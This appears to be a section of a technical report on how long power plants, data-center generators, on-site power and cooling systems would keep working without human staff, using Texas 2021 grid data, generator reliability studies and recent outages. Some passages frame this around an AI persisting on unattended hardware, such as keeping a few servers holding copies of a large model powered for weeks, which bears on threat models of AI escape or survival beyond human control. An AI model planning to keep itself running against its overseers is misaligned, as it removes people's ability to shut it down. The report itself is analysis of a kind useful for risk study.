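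Pipelines held up much better than wells. Most compressors ran on gas, and the major sites had backup power for their controls. Over 13 days, companies reported 128 incidents at compressor stations, of which 20 (about 16 percent) reduced the flow. That is about three reductions every two days. Most companies had crews at their stations around the clock, and they resolved even the serious incidents in 25 hours on average. Without crews, broken stations would stay broken and their number would grow, though more slowly in mild weather.

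The grid came close to collapse just before 2 a.m. on 15 February. ERCOT ordered its first 1,000 MW cut at 1:20, but plants kept failing faster than operators could disconnect customers. At 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation to protect the plants. It rose back above that level after four minutes and 23 seconds. Operators had cut off 10,500 MW of demand by 2 a.m., and the total reached 20,000 MW that evening.

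Automatic relays might not have saved the grid without the operators. They start disconnecting customers at 59.3 Hz, and the frequency bottomed out at 59.304 Hz. Without the operators' cuts, it would almost certainly have fallen further and triggered the relays. But if it had settled between 59.3 and 59.4 Hz, the relays would not have disconnected any customers, and the plants' timer would have run out.

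Even if the relays had worked in time, they might not have cut enough demand. ERCOT keeps at least a quarter of demand available for automatic cuts, which was about 16,000 MW that night, and the operators eventually needed to cut 20,000 MW. Demand would have been lower with nobody at home or at work, which might have made the automatic cuts sufficient. A similarly cold night would probably still bring down an unattended Texas grid, mostly because frozen plants and wells would stay frozen.

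Many of the units that tripped had no damaged machinery. Steam plants measure the water level in a boiler drum by comparing the pressure in two narrow, water-filled lines. The water in these lines does not flow, so it freezes easily. A frozen line gives a false reading, which causes the controls to shut down a healthy plant. The fix can be as simple as thawing a pipe, but it requires someone on site.

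### Coal plants

Coal plants keep weeks of fuel outdoors but only hours of it in the bunkers that feed the boiler. Una put the average stockpile at 45 to 60 days, and in recent years American plants have often held more, partly because they burn less. Bulldozers push coal from the pile onto a conveyor, which carries it up to the bunkers. These hold between 8 and a little over 24 hours of fuel at full output, but they are rarely full at the start and rarely drain evenly, so a plant might begin losing power after two to four hours without refilling. Deliveries would also end. Crump (2022) notes in *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* that a blackout stops coal trains even when crews are available, because railway signals and dispatch centers lose power.

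Lower demand would make the coal in the bunkers last longer. If automatic generation control turned a plant down to 40 percent of its full output, a 24-hour bunker would last about 60 hours. The plant would probably need its operators before then. In Una's experience, a coal plant raises a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. Some are minor, such as a reminder to flush the ash system, but others warn that the steam is too hot or the coal is running low. Ash also has to be removed from the bottom of the boiler, usually at least once a shift.

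Una's estimate of 12 to 18 hours before many coal plants trip would hold if about one ignored alarm in eleven led to a trip. With one alarm every two hours, about seven or eight pass in 15 hours. If each ignored alarm has a chance *q* of leading to a trip, the probability that the plant is still running after 15 hours is (1 − *q*)<sup>7.5</sup>, which is one half when *q* is about 9 percent. I see no reason to think 9 percent is too high for the older plants that make up most of the American coal fleet, though newer controls would do better.

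The United States now relies less on coal, so it would lose less of its generation in the early hours. If every coal plant stopped on Una's schedule, the country would lose about a sixth of its generation, compared with half in her day. A grid with much lower demand might cope with losing a sixth. But gas is now the largest source, and it depends on pipelines that her experts expected to keep working for one to three days. If both estimates are right, losing coal and gas would remove more than half of all generation by the end of the third day, so the newer mix mostly delays the loss by a day or two.

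### Nuclear plants

Reactors go 18 to 24 months between refuelings, and Una mentions two that ran for more than 700 days. If everybody disappeared on a random day, the average reactor would have most of a year of fuel left. The absence of a crew or the loss of the grid would stop it before it ran out of fuel.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a licensed operator at the controls and a senior operator in the control room whenever a reactor is running. Those rules apply to the owner, but an empty control room does not by itself shut down a reactor. During a shift, the crew checks instruments, measures coolant leaks, tests safety equipment and makes small adjustments.

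One of these adjustments is to the boron in the cooling water of the most common type of reactor. Boron absorbs neutrons and slows the reaction, so operators dilute it as the fuel wears out. If nobody does, the water cools slightly and the reactor loses a little power each day. Plants already run this way at the end of a fuel cycle, when almost no boron is left to remove, and they typically lose about 1 percent of output a day. So a missed boron adjustment would take weeks to stop a reactor.

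Other faults can stop a reactor in seconds. Sensors measure its power, pressure, water level and coolant flow, and if any of these leaves its safe range, the control rods drop into the core and end the chain reaction. In the Texas storm, a reactor at the South Texas Project shut down after a frozen sensing line disrupted its water supply.

Una asked two nuclear operators how long a modern plant would run unattended, and they guessed perhaps a few days to a week. That may be too short. American reactors trip unexpectedly less than once a year each on average, so if an unattended one lasted only five days, crews would now have to be preventing at least 70 trips for each one that happens. This is possible, since much of their work is making small corrections, but a few weeks seems just as plausible.

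If the grid fails first, the reactor normally shuts down, as nine American reactors did in the blackout of August 2003. A few Canadian reactors reduced power instead and reconnected within hours, but they had crews at the controls. Fuel in a stopped reactor still gives off about 6 or 7 percent of its earlier heat at first, and about half a percent after a day, so diesel generators start up to run the cooling pumps. American plants generally store about a week's worth of diesel. Without people to refill the tanks or restart the reactor, the site becomes a radiation hazard and produces no more electricity.

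### Hydroelectric plants

Hydroelectric plants need the least attention of the large conventional sources. Many already have nobody on site for most of the day. An operator in a distant control center starts the turbines and sets their output, and a crew visits for inspections and repairs. Una thought most plants in good condition would run unattended for days or weeks, and she noted that the water behind a dam is often enough for weeks or months of operation.

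The water does not always last that long. A plant's power is

$$P = \eta \, \rho \, g \, Q \, H$$

where η is the efficiency, ρ the density of water, *g* the acceleration of gravity, *Q* the flow and *H* the height the water falls. With a drop of 100 meters, a flow of 100 cubic meters a second and 90 percent efficiency, this gives about 88 MW. If the reservoir can safely give up 50 million cubic meters, it would run dry in just under six days with no river flowing in, and in about twelve if the river replaced half the water. The largest reservoirs hold more than a year of river flow. Small plants that use the river as it comes have almost no reserve, but their turbines adjust to the flow automatically.

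Too much water can also be a problem. If nobody opens the spillway gates during a flood, the reservoir keeps rising. In December 2005, a reservoir at the remotely operated Taum Sauk plant in Missouri overflowed and broke open because its water-level sensors had come loose and the pumps kept filling it. Such events are rare, and debris is a more common limit. Unless someone clears the branches and leaves that collect on the metal racks in front of the intakes, less water gets through and the turbine loses power or trips. Some plants have automatic rakes. A hot bearing or low oil pressure would also shut down a hydro plant, and nobody would be there to restart it.

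### Wind, solar and grid batteries

Wind and solar plants need no fuel and consist of many small units, so they fail gradually. A wind turbine turns into the wind and adjusts its blades automatically, but it also shuts down for many reasons, from a faulty sensor to an overheated gearbox. Staff at a control center restart some of the stopped turbines remotely, and technicians climb the tower to fix the rest.

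If turbines stop at random at a rate of λ a year and nobody restarts them, the share still running after *t* years is *e*<sup>−λt</sup>. Surveys of turbines on land have often found around two failures a year that need a repair, which leaves half the turbines running after about four months. If smaller stops, which somebody normally clears remotely, happen once a month, half would be idle after three weeks. Weather can make this much worse. FERC and NERC found that wind farms made up 27 percent of the units that failed in the 2021 storm, mainly because of ice on the blades.

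A solar farm has fewer moving parts. Its panels lose only about half a percent of their output a year, although dust and weeds reduce it further. The weakest part is usually the inverter, which turns the panels' direct current into the grid's alternating current. When an inverter fails, a block of panels stops and the rest keep working. A farm could probably produce power for months, perhaps years, unless something trips at its single connection to the grid.

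Wind and solar plants usually shut off when the grid fails, even in full sunshine or strong wind. Most of their inverters are grid-following, which means that they measure the rise and fall of the grid's voltage and feed in current to match it. A grid-forming inverter can create its own voltage. Engineers have installed some, mainly with batteries, but most plants do not have them.

Grid batteries respond within a fraction of a second, but most store only two to four hours of output. Their owners' software controls when they charge and discharge, using prices and schedules from people and markets. Without new instructions, some batteries would sit idle and others would repeat their last schedule. Batteries need cooling, and their controls disconnect them if the cells get too hot.

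National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) argued that a small local grid combining solar or wind power with batteries and automatic controls could run by itself "for days, weeks, or possibly even years". Days or weeks is reasonable if the equipment is new and the batteries can last through the night and a run of cloudy days. Years would require the inverters and controls, which the whole grid depends on, to go that long without a fault, and the article cites no system that has done so. The article also claimed that fossil-fuel plants would trip within 24 hours without a continuous fuel supply. That agrees with Una's figures for coal but is pessimistic for a gas turbine on a pipeline that still has pressure.

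### The estimates compared

These durations assume that the grid stays up and there is no extreme weather. Modern automation could raise the ranges that are based on Una's judgment.

| Plant type | Unattended duration | What runs out first | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours for many; up to 2 or 3 days at low output | Answers to alarms, then coal in the bunkers | One practitioner's judgment (Una); bunker sizes are well known |
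| Gas, combined-cycle | 1 to 2 days | Attention to the steam equipment | One practitioner's judgment |
| Gas, simple-cycle | 1 to 3 days, longer if the pipeline holds | Pressure in the pipeline | One plant's routine, expert guesses and the Texas record |
| Nuclear | A few days to a few weeks | Small corrections by the crew | Two operators' guess, set against the low trip rate of staffed reactors |
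| Hydroelectric | Days to weeks, sometimes months | Clear intakes, the right water level, or a restart after a fault | Long experience of remote operation, but with repair crews available |
| Wind | Half the turbines idle after 3 weeks to 4 months | Resets and repairs | Failure surveys, with a calculation that assumes random faults |
| Solar | Months, perhaps years, with output declining | Inverter repairs | General engineering experience; no record of an abandoned fleet |
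| Grid batteries | 2 to 4 hours per charge | Instructions to recharge | Storage sizes are well known; unattended behavior is a guess |

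## Batteries, diesel generators and private power plants at the data center

A data center can keep running when the grid fails. Most large ones have batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators that run until their fuel is gone, usually after a day or more. Some new AI campuses generate their own electricity and hardly use the grid.

### The first minute

In the usual design, a UPS converts the grid's alternating current to direct current and then back to alternating current for the servers. Its batteries connect to the direct-current part in the middle, so they take over the instant the grid fails. According to the equipment maker ABB, they last 2 to 10 minutes, depending on the size of the battery bank.

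A controller usually waits a few seconds in case the power comes back and then signals the generators to start. An electric starter motor with its own battery turns each engine, which reaches full speed in about ten seconds. The generators match their frequencies, and automatic transfer switches move the building from the grid to generator power. This normally takes less than a minute and requires no human action, although some cooling equipment stops and has to restart. If an engine doesn't start, the batteries still have minutes of power left, which allows time for another attempt.

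Power is still the most common cause of serious data center outages. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports on surveys by the Uptime Institute, which sets reliability standards for data centers. In the latest survey, 45 percent of operators blamed power for their most recent impactful outage, down from 54 percent a year earlier. Only 96 operators answered that question, so the drop may be partly chance. When operators named the most common causes of their power outages, 39 percent included UPS failures, 34 percent included failures in switching between the grid and the generators, and 28 percent included generator failures. The Institute doesn't treat a grid failure as a primary cause, because it expects a resilient site to keep running through one.

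These figures come from sites with staff, and 92 percent of operators said human error had contributed at least slightly to their serious outages. The most common error was failing to follow procedures. An empty building would avoid such mistakes, but no one would be there to close a stuck breaker or bypass a failed UPS. Half of all operators had no impactful outage in three years, so the changeover evidently works most of the time.

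AI sites may be less prepared. According to Donnellan and colleagues, builders constructed some large training sites quickly, using designs with relatively little resilience, similar to those of cryptocurrency mines, though newer sites tend toward higher standards. A training site without generators would halt within minutes of losing grid power.

### How long the fuel lasts

The Uptime Institute grades data centers in four tiers. Staff can service any part of a Tier III site without shutting down the computers, and a Tier IV site also survives any single equipment failure. The trade magazine Mission Critical reported that the Institute had added a minimum of 12 hours of generator fuel to its standard, measured at "N" capacity, meaning the equipment a site needs to carry its full load. Many owners store more, and ABB gives 24 to 72 hours as the usual range.

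A liter of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat, and a large engine turns roughly 40 percent of it into electricity, so each kWh takes about 0.25 liters. A site that draws 100 MW therefore burns

$$100{,}000\ \text{kW} \times 0.25\ \text{L/kWh} = 25{,}000\ \text{liters an hour}$$

or 1.2 million liters in 48 hours, about 35 to 40 tanker trucks. A priority contract with a fuel supplier extends the run only while drivers and fuel depots are working. With nobody to deliver fuel, a grid that lasted one day and tanks that lasted two would give the site about three days of power.

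Using less power stretches the fuel. Suppose the computers draw 80 MW of the 100 MW. Removing their heat and converting their power takes another 16 MW, which falls in proportion as they do less, and pumps, controls and network equipment take a fixed 4 MW. If the computers draw *P* megawatts, the fuel lasts

$$T = \frac{1{,}200{,}000}{250\,(4 + 1.2P)}\ \text{hours}$$

| What is running | Site draws | Fuel lasts |
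|---|---|---|
| All servers at full power | 100 MW | 2 days |
| Half the servers, the rest off | 52 MW | 3.8 days |
| All servers on, chips idle | 23 MW | 8.6 days |
| 100 servers of 10 kW each, the rest off | 5.2 MW | 38 days |
| No servers, fixed equipment only | 4 MW | 50 days |

The idle row assumes that a server's power draw falls by the same percentage as its chips' draw. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for steadier data center power supplies, gives an 80 percent drop for an NVIDIA H100, a widely used accelerator. Other parts of the server save less, so 8.6 days is optimistic. Idling also wastes fuel, because idle chips draw power without computing anything. If 100 servers run at full power and the rest are switched off, the fuel lasts 38 days, and each of those servers could hold a complete copy of a large model. With fewer servers running, the fixed 4 MW load uses most of the fuel,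 so further cuts in computing add little time.

The generators also limit how much fuel the site can save by cutting its load. Engine makers generally advise against running a diesel for long below about 30 percent of its rated output, because the cylinders get too cool to burn all the fuel and the exhaust system fouls. If the site has 50 generators of 2 MW, each serving its own block of the building, running them all at 30 percent produces 30 MW. Engines are less efficient at low load, so they burn about 9,000 liters an hour. The fuel then lasts five and a half days, even if the computers need far less power.

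A site can get around this by running fewer generators, which is easy if they all feed the same cables and draw from the same tank. But many sites have a separate tank under each generator, and the fuel under a stopped generator can't reach a running one without pipes and pumps. Running the 50 blocks one after another could in theory make the fuel last about nine months, but the starter batteries and controls in the shut-down blocks would run down within weeks unless a running block kept them charged.

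An unattended site stretches its fuel in these ways only if somebody has already programmed it to. Otherwise, the servers keep running as they were, and the tanks drain at close to the normal rate.

### Whether the generators outlast the fuel

Marqusee, Ericson and Jenket (2020), in *Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability and Installation Energy Security*, compared records of generators for the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a US government laboratory. They wanted to know how well diesel backup would protect military bases in a long blackout. They separated the chance that a generator fails to start from the chance that it fails while running, because older statistics had mixed the two. For a running machine, they assumed a constant rate of failure, so the chance that it is still running after *t* hours is

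$$R(t) = e^{-t/M}$$

where *M* is the mean running time to failure. The last two columns below apply this formula to a 48-hour run and to a site that has 55 generators of 2 MW and needs 50 of them.

| Generators in the records | Fail to start | Mean running time to failure | Chance that one runs 48 hours | Average time until a sixth of 55 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 well-maintained machines up to 2 MW | 0.13% | 1,662 hours | 97% | 8 days |
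| 232 machines at US nuclear plants, most over 1 MW | 0.66% | 636 hours | 93% | 3 days |
| 147 poorly maintained machines in Hong Kong | 1.65% | 61 hours | 46% | 7 hours |

A set of 55 running generators has failures 55 times as often as a single generator. In the best-maintained group, where each generator runs an average of 1,662 hours before failing, the first failure comes after about 30 hours on average (1,662 ÷ 55), the second about 31 hours later (1,662 ÷ 54), and so on. The sixth failure leaves 49 generators to carry a load that needs 50. Unless the controls then switch off some of the computers, the remaining generators will be overloaded and may shut down one after another.

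A 48-hour fuel supply would therefore usually run out before too many well-kept generators failed. Badly kept generators would fail within hours, before the fuel ran out. The Hong Kong figures are one example of poor maintenance, not an average, but 17 percent of the sites in a separate American survey also had below-average maintenance. A data center with a paid maintenance contract probably resembles one of the better-maintained groups.

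Backup power is much more reliable when generators share the load. In NREL's model of a base, 7 to 13 percent of buildings lose power by the end of a week if each has its own generator, while the shortfall is under 1 percent of demand if the generators feed a common network. Both figures assume that failures are independent, but generators at one site share a fuel supplier and a maintenance crew, and are often the same age and model. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Five more reasons generators fail when you need them the most* lists ordinary causes of failure, including dead starter batteries, flooded fuel pumps, and diesel that forms wax in extreme cold and clogs the filters.

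Even with unlimited fuel, the engines would eventually stop for lack of maintenance. A 2 MW engine holds a few hundred liters of oil and typically burns half a liter to a liter an hour. If it shuts down after losing 100 liters, it can run for four to eight days without a top-up, although some sites have tanks that refill it automatically. Manufacturers usually call for new oil and filters every 250 to 500 running hours, or every 10 to 21 days. An engine can run past a missed service, but its filters clog and its bearings wear faster, so the constant failure rate in NREL's formula becomes too low. Repairing a failed generator took 37 hours on average, including finding the parts and the technician.

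Caterpillar's *Application of Cat® Generator Sets in Tier III and Tier IV* (2013) quotes the Uptime Institute's rule that generators in its top two tiers must have no limit on consecutive hours of operation at N demand. The rule concerns how much power an engine can safely produce around the clock, and some makers meet it by lowering the rated output, as the engine builder Cummins explains. Engines that meet the rule still need oil.

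Natural gas generators don't need a fuel tank, but they depend on the pipeline. NREL found that gas and diesel backup are almost equally likely to fail in most regions. That comparison assumes an ordinary blackout, in which people keep the gas flowing. Without them, the pressure in the pipeline might last one to three days, about as long as the fuel in a good-sized diesel tank.

### Two long runs on generators

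In October 2012, Hurricane Sandy flooded the basement of 75 Broad Street in Lower Manhattan, which held the fuel pumps for the hosting company Peer 1's data center on the 17th floor. The generator upstairs still worked, but it could draw fuel only from the small tank beside it. Staff and customers kept the computers running by carrying diesel up the stairs in buckets for the next few days. Without them, the generator would have stopped within hours, even though there was plenty of fuel below.

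The most recent long diesel run was at a Vantage data center in Loudoun County, Virginia, which gets its power from eight gas turbines and has dozens of diesel generators as backup. It is the only self-powered data center in the state, according to Wittenberg (2026), *Emails show how Virginia regulators downplayed data center health concerns*. On 16 July 2026 the turbines went offline and the diesels ran for almost 24 hours (Williams, 2026, *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution*). Williams doesn't say what stopped the turbines or brought them back. Eight turbines rarely break down on the same day by coincidence, so the cause was probably something they share, such as the gas supply, the controls or the switching equipment.

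The diesel generators at Vantage worked, and a normal tank can cover a one-day run. But the site had people to find the fault and restart the turbines. Without them, the campus would have lost power when the diesel ran out, even though the public grid was still working.

### Campuses that make their own power

Developers build private power plants mainly to save time. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* says that a good builder can finish a data center in under a year, while its power supply might take a decade. Training campuses are also getting very large, and now range from 300 MW to 10,000 MW, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026).

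The research firm Cleanview counts 59 data centers that plan to make some of their own power, with a combined capacity of about 90,000 MW. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reports that count and one from Occam Edge, an infrastructure risk firm, which tracks 12 projects with 10,600 MW of announced capacity where on-site power is the main supply. Both counts include plans that may never be carried out. Some sites are off the grid only temporarily. Elon Musk's company xAI started its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis on mobile gas turbines and later connected it to the grid.

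Gas turbines are the quickest to install, and Colossus 2 uses them as well. They need a continuous supply of gas at sufficient pressure, so a campus that generates its own power still depends on wells and compressors hundreds of kilometers away. A few campuses could store liquefied gas on site, but they would need a great deal of it, because a 1,000 MW campus with simple-cycle turbines would burn more than 200,000 cubic meters of gas an hour.

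Fuel cells need the same pipeline. The type that data centers mostly use makes electricity by reacting natural gas with oxygen from the air, without burning the gas or turning a shaft. A large installation consists of many small modules, so it loses power gradually as they fail. The modules and the filters that remove sulfur from the gas wear out and need replacing after some years. That wear wouldn't matter in the first weeks, but the gas supply would. In July 2026 New Mexico's top land official rejected the pipeline that was to supply the fuel cells at Project Jupiter, a 2,500 MW campus planned in the state for the software company Oracle. The rejection could delay the project by years.

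Solar panels with batteries need no deliveries, but the installation has to be very large. A site that draws 100 MW uses 2,400 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. In winter, a sunny location might yield 4 MWh a day from each megawatt of panels, so the site needs about 600 MW of them. Most of that output comes in about eight hours, so the batteries must cover the other sixteen, or 1,600 MWh. A day with a quarter of the usual sun yields only 600 MWh, and the site loses power overnight unless it has far more storage, a gas or diesel backup, or software that throttles the computers. Cutting the site's draw to a quarter of normal would let it run on that day's solar output alone.

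Throttling therefore helps a solar campus more than a diesel one, because it can carry the solar site through spells of bad weather until inverters or batteries fail, but can only delay the day the diesel runs out. Of the three designs, solar with batteries is the only one that might run for months without people, if the batteries can set the frequency on their own and the controls can cut the load without human approval.

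### Problems in 2026, and the damage from AI load swings

Off-grid campuses have had trouble running even with full crews. Axios reports that a campus in Abilene, Texas, part of OpenAI's Stargate program, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of faults in its power and cooling equipment. *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026, Bloomberg) cites one anonymous person who works on financing such sites and estimates that some are available only about 80 percent of the time, which would mean 73 days of downtime a year. Donnellan and colleagues consider the risks of large on-site power plants still unclear because the plants are so new.

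The computers cause part of the trouble. Whenever the chips in a training run pause to exchange results, their power draw falls within milliseconds, and it jumps back when they resume. One specialist told Malik that in a 1,000 MW data center, half the load can switch off and on every few seconds.

Turbines are badly suited to an electrical load that keeps swinging. A large turbine and its generator are a row of heavy wheels on one long shaft. When the load changes suddenly, the force on the generator changes while the steam or hot gas keeps pushing the turbine wheels as before, so the shaft twists. It then springs back and forth at its natural frequencies, and the motion typically takes 4 to 30 seconds to die down, according to *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life* (Hossain, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026). If the load keeps swinging near one of those frequencies, the twists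 build on each other.

Repeated twisting eventually cracks the steel. Below a certain stress, called the endurance limit, practically no damage accumulates, and above it each cycle uses up part of the shaft's life. A swing every two seconds makes a million cycles in 23 days. For a power swing of a given frequency, Hossain and colleagues calculate the largest safe size as

$$P_{\max} = \min_r \frac{\sigma_r}{G_r}$$

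where σ<sub>r</sub> is the largest repeated stress that section *r* of the shaft can bear without damage, and *G*<sub>r</sub> is the stress that each megawatt of swing causes there. Near a natural frequency *G*<sub>r</sub> is very large, so even a small swing can do harm. Shafts have broken this way before. At the Mohave power station in southern Nevada, an interaction with a transmission line set off the twisting, and the shaft system failed in 1970 and again in 1971.

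Grid companies have started to propose limits on rapid changes in demand. ERCOT wants large customers not to change their demand repeatedly by more than 10 MW within five seconds, and a 500 MW swing is fifty times that. Other proposals range from 160 kW in Alberta to 25 MW at the American Transmission Company, though they measure the change over different periods. Hossain and colleagues complain that none of the companies has justified its number, and the wide range supports their complaint. Tesla, which sells batteries that smooth such swings, funded their study and employs two of its authors. It therefore has a commercial interest in the problem, but this doesn't change the mechanics of the shaft.

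Malik's sources report that cranks have broken off small gas engines at data centers and that turbines have cracked at small sites in Britain. One person said that turbines at Colossus had developed cracks before xAI added batteries to smooth the load. At some sites, batteries used this way needed replacing within months or even weeks. Operators can also make the chips do useless arithmetic during the pauses, which keeps the load steady but wastes power. *EasyRider* proposes a filter in each rack, with electronic components to absorb the fastest changes in load and batteries for the slower ones.

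Batteries that smooth swings in power demand and wear out in weeks would also limit how long a site could run without people, but other failures would probably come first. The swings come from training, and a large training run would probably fail before the batteries did. A campus that only answers queries has a much steadier load.

The end of the training run is itself a hazard for an off-grid campus. Suppose a campus runs on 1,200 MW of turbines that store four seconds' worth of their output, and a crash in the training run cuts demand by 500 MW. By the formula for the grid's frequency, the frequency starts to rise by

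$$\frac{500 \times 60}{2 \times 4{,}800} \approx 3.1\ \text{Hz per second}$$

which is about fifty times faster than when the Eastern Interconnection loses 3,000 MW. The frequency would be 1.5 Hz too high, the limit that Hossain and colleagues use to protect turbine blades, in half a second. Batteries can respond in that time, and governors mostly can't. If the batteries are missing or worn out, the turbines trip and the whole campus switches to diesel, although nothing is broken and the gas is still flowing. Somebody then has to restart the turbines before the tanks run dry.

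## Cooling and water supply

A 100 MW data center has to remove almost 100 MW of heat for as long as it runs. The cooling equipment has its own pumps and controls, and often its own water supply, and any of these can fail while the power stays on. The servers then overheat and shut down automatically, even if the backup generators still have fuel.

### From the chip to the outdoor air

In an air-cooled hall, fans blow room air over a finned metal heat sink on each chip, and air handlers then cool the warm air by passing it over coils that carry cold water. Dense AI racks produce too much heat for this, so each accelerator has a cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels that coolant flows through. Removing 1 MW of heat takes about 24 liters of water a second, or about 83,000 liters of air, if the water or air warms by 10 °C.

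The coolant flows from the rack to a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet with pumps and a heat exchanger, where it passes its heat to the building's water without mixing with it. The building's water usually goes on to a chiller, which works like a refrigerator, using a compressor and refrigerant to move heat from the cold water into a warmer loop. That loop releases the heat outdoors, either in a cooling tower, which evaporates some of the water, or in a dry cooler, which blows air over closed pipes.

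The heat has to get through every stage, so a failure at any of them stops the cooling unless there is a working spare.

| Stage | What moves the heat | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip to coolant or air | Cold plate, or heat sink and fan | Blocked channels, dead fan |
| Rack to distribution unit | Coolant, pumps, a flow valve on each rack | Pump trip, stuck valve, clogged filter, burst hose |
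| Distribution unit to building water | Heat exchanger | Deposits on its surfaces, blocked strainer |
| Building water to chiller | Large pumps | Pump trip, or a controller that does not restart the pumps |
| Chiller to outdoor loop | Compressor and refrigerant | Power dip, low water flow, high pressure, refrigerant loss |
| Outdoor loop to air | Pumps, fans, cooling tower or dry cooler | Failed fan, dry or frozen tower, mineral scale |

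Some of these parts serve many servers. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) models six racks that share one distribution unit and compete for its pump capacity. With 72 accelerators in each rack, one failed unit would stop more than 400 of them, though most units have a spare pump. Cold plates rarely cover everything in a rack. Memory, power supplies and network cards often give off heat to the room, so a liquid-cooled hall may also need working air cooling.

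The temperature of a chip depends directly on the temperature of its coolant. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) uses a simple relation for a whole rack, which for a single chip becomes

$$T_{\text{chip}} = T_{\text{coolant}} + P \times R$$

where *P* is the chip's power and *R* is the thermal resistance, the number of degrees by which the chip is hotter than the incoming coolant for each watt. For a 1,000-watt chip and a resistance of 0.04 °C per watt, a plausible round number, the chip runs 40 °C hotter than the coolant. It is at 67 °C with coolant at 27 °C. With coolant at 45 °C it reaches 85 °C, near the point where many chips begin to slow down. Every degree the coolant gains, the chip gains too.

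### How quickly a hall or a rack overheats

When the heat can't get out, it warms whatever is holding it. The rate is

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{P}{m\,c}$$

where *P* is the heat in watts, *m* the mass that absorbs it and *c* the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. Ten cubic meters of water weigh 10,000 kg, and each kilogram takes 4,186 joules per degree, so 1 MW warms them by about 0.024 °C a second, or 10 °C in seven minutes.

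Chillers usually draw too much power to run from the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), so they stop when the grid fails and may need several minutes to restart after the generators take over. A tank of cold water can cool the chips during that gap, but only if the UPS also powers the pumps that circulate the water.

The next table applies the formula to four cases, assuming a hall with 5,000 cubic meters of air and 100 racks of one metric ton each.

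| Heat source | What absorbs the heat | Time to warm by 25 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MW hall | The air alone | 2.5 minutes |
| 1 MW hall | The air and the metal of the racks | 23 minutes |
| 1 MW of liquid-cooled racks, pumps running | 10 cubic meters of water | 17 minutes |
| 5 kW module, coolant stopped | The 25 kg module itself | 1 minute |

The last row comes from *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026). It was calculated for computers in space, but a module that has lost its coolant heats up at nearly the same rate on the ground. The paper concludes that the hardware must cut its own power within seconds, because moving the work to other machines takes too long. An AI running on this hardware therefore has no time to respond to a pump failure.

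In practice, ordinary halls heat much more slowly. When cooling stopped in a Dutch data center in July 2026, the hall took two hours and five minutes to reach 44 °C, according to Google Cloud's *Incident Report* (2026). If it started near 25 °C, it warmed about seven times more slowly than the second row of the table implies. The servers were probably drawing much less than 1 MW for that much metal and air, one row in the hall had lost power altogether, and the floor and walls also absorb heat. Some equipment got hot sooner, with network switches passing 60 °C after 41 minutes and six groups of storage machines shut down automatically by 68 minutes.

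If its cooling fails, an air-cooled hall can run for roughly 20 minutes to a few hours before overheating. A dense liquid-cooled rack has about a minute if its pumps stop, and perhaps 15 minutes if only the chillers stop.

### Outages that began in minutes

The Dutch failure started with a voltage dip of 3 milliseconds, shorter than the ones that made data centers in Northern Virginia disconnect from the grid. Protective breakers cut both of the building's power feeds, and one of its two backup systems failed to take over. The controller for the chillers also went offline, so it never signaled the water pumps to restart. The chillers still had power but shut down because no water was flowing through them. Construction work had put a second cooling system out of use.

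Staff got the water moving again by switching the pumps from automatic to manual mode. Cooling fully recovered four hours and 41 minutes after the dip. By then Google's engineers had shut down every machine they could reach, and a technician later had to come to the site to restart equipment needed for the recovery. As far as the report shows, nothing in the pumps or chillers was broken, but without people they would have stayed off indefinitely.

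Repeated power dips can also damage the machinery. On 12 August 2026, two grid disturbances 25 minutes apart hit a RadiusDC data center in Phoenix. *RadiusDC PHXDC01 Cooling Outage* (2026), a report by the tenant 1GServers, describes chillers failing one after another as each lost power. Workers had to replace damaged parts, and a crane delivered a temporary chiller with its own generator. The heat also affected the breakers that feed customers' racks, so the cooling failure may have cut power to parts of the building that still had a working supply.

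During Amazon's outage in Northern Virginia in May 2026, servers in one data center shut themselves down when it got too hot, according to company status updates reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Amazon's engineers worked throughout and needed about 21 and a half hours to restore the cooling to its earlier capacity. The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia* noted that the company had not said why the cooling fell behind.

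### Outages in extreme heat and cold

London reached a record 40 °C on 19 July 2022. At 2:33 that afternoon, local time, Google's engineers got an alert about two cooling systems at one of the company's data centers there. They began looking for remedies half an hour later. Shortly after 4 p.m. they ended 42 percent of the low-priority jobs in the region, partly to reduce the heat. This was not enough, and at 6:05 they switched off the servers in the building. Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022) attributes the incident to the simultaneous failure of several redundant cooling systems, combined with the heat outside. Repairs took until 10:13 p.m. The report doesn't give the temperature inside the hall.

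Spare cooling units protect against a single breakdown, but hot weather strains every unit at once. On the day Google's building failed, Oracle also shut down some equipment in London to prevent what it called "uncontrolled hardware failures" (Tech Newsday's *Google And Oracle Data Cloud Shut Down As U.K. Battles Heatwave*), and Data Center Dynamics (2022) lists an outage at Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital group. The hospitals needed six weeks to restore all their services, and people at London data centers hosed down the rooftop cooling equipment (ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте*, a Russian report on a Portsmouth hospital whose chillers failed in a later heatwave).

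Cold weather has stopped data centers too. The best-known case is the data center failure in Aurora, Illinois, in November 2025, which halted trading on CME, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. CyrusOne, the data center's owner, first warned its clients of problems at 4:19 a.m. on 27 November, according to a confidential report described in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME told its clients that its markets had halted at 8:41 p.m., more than 16 hours later. The halt lasted about 10 hours.

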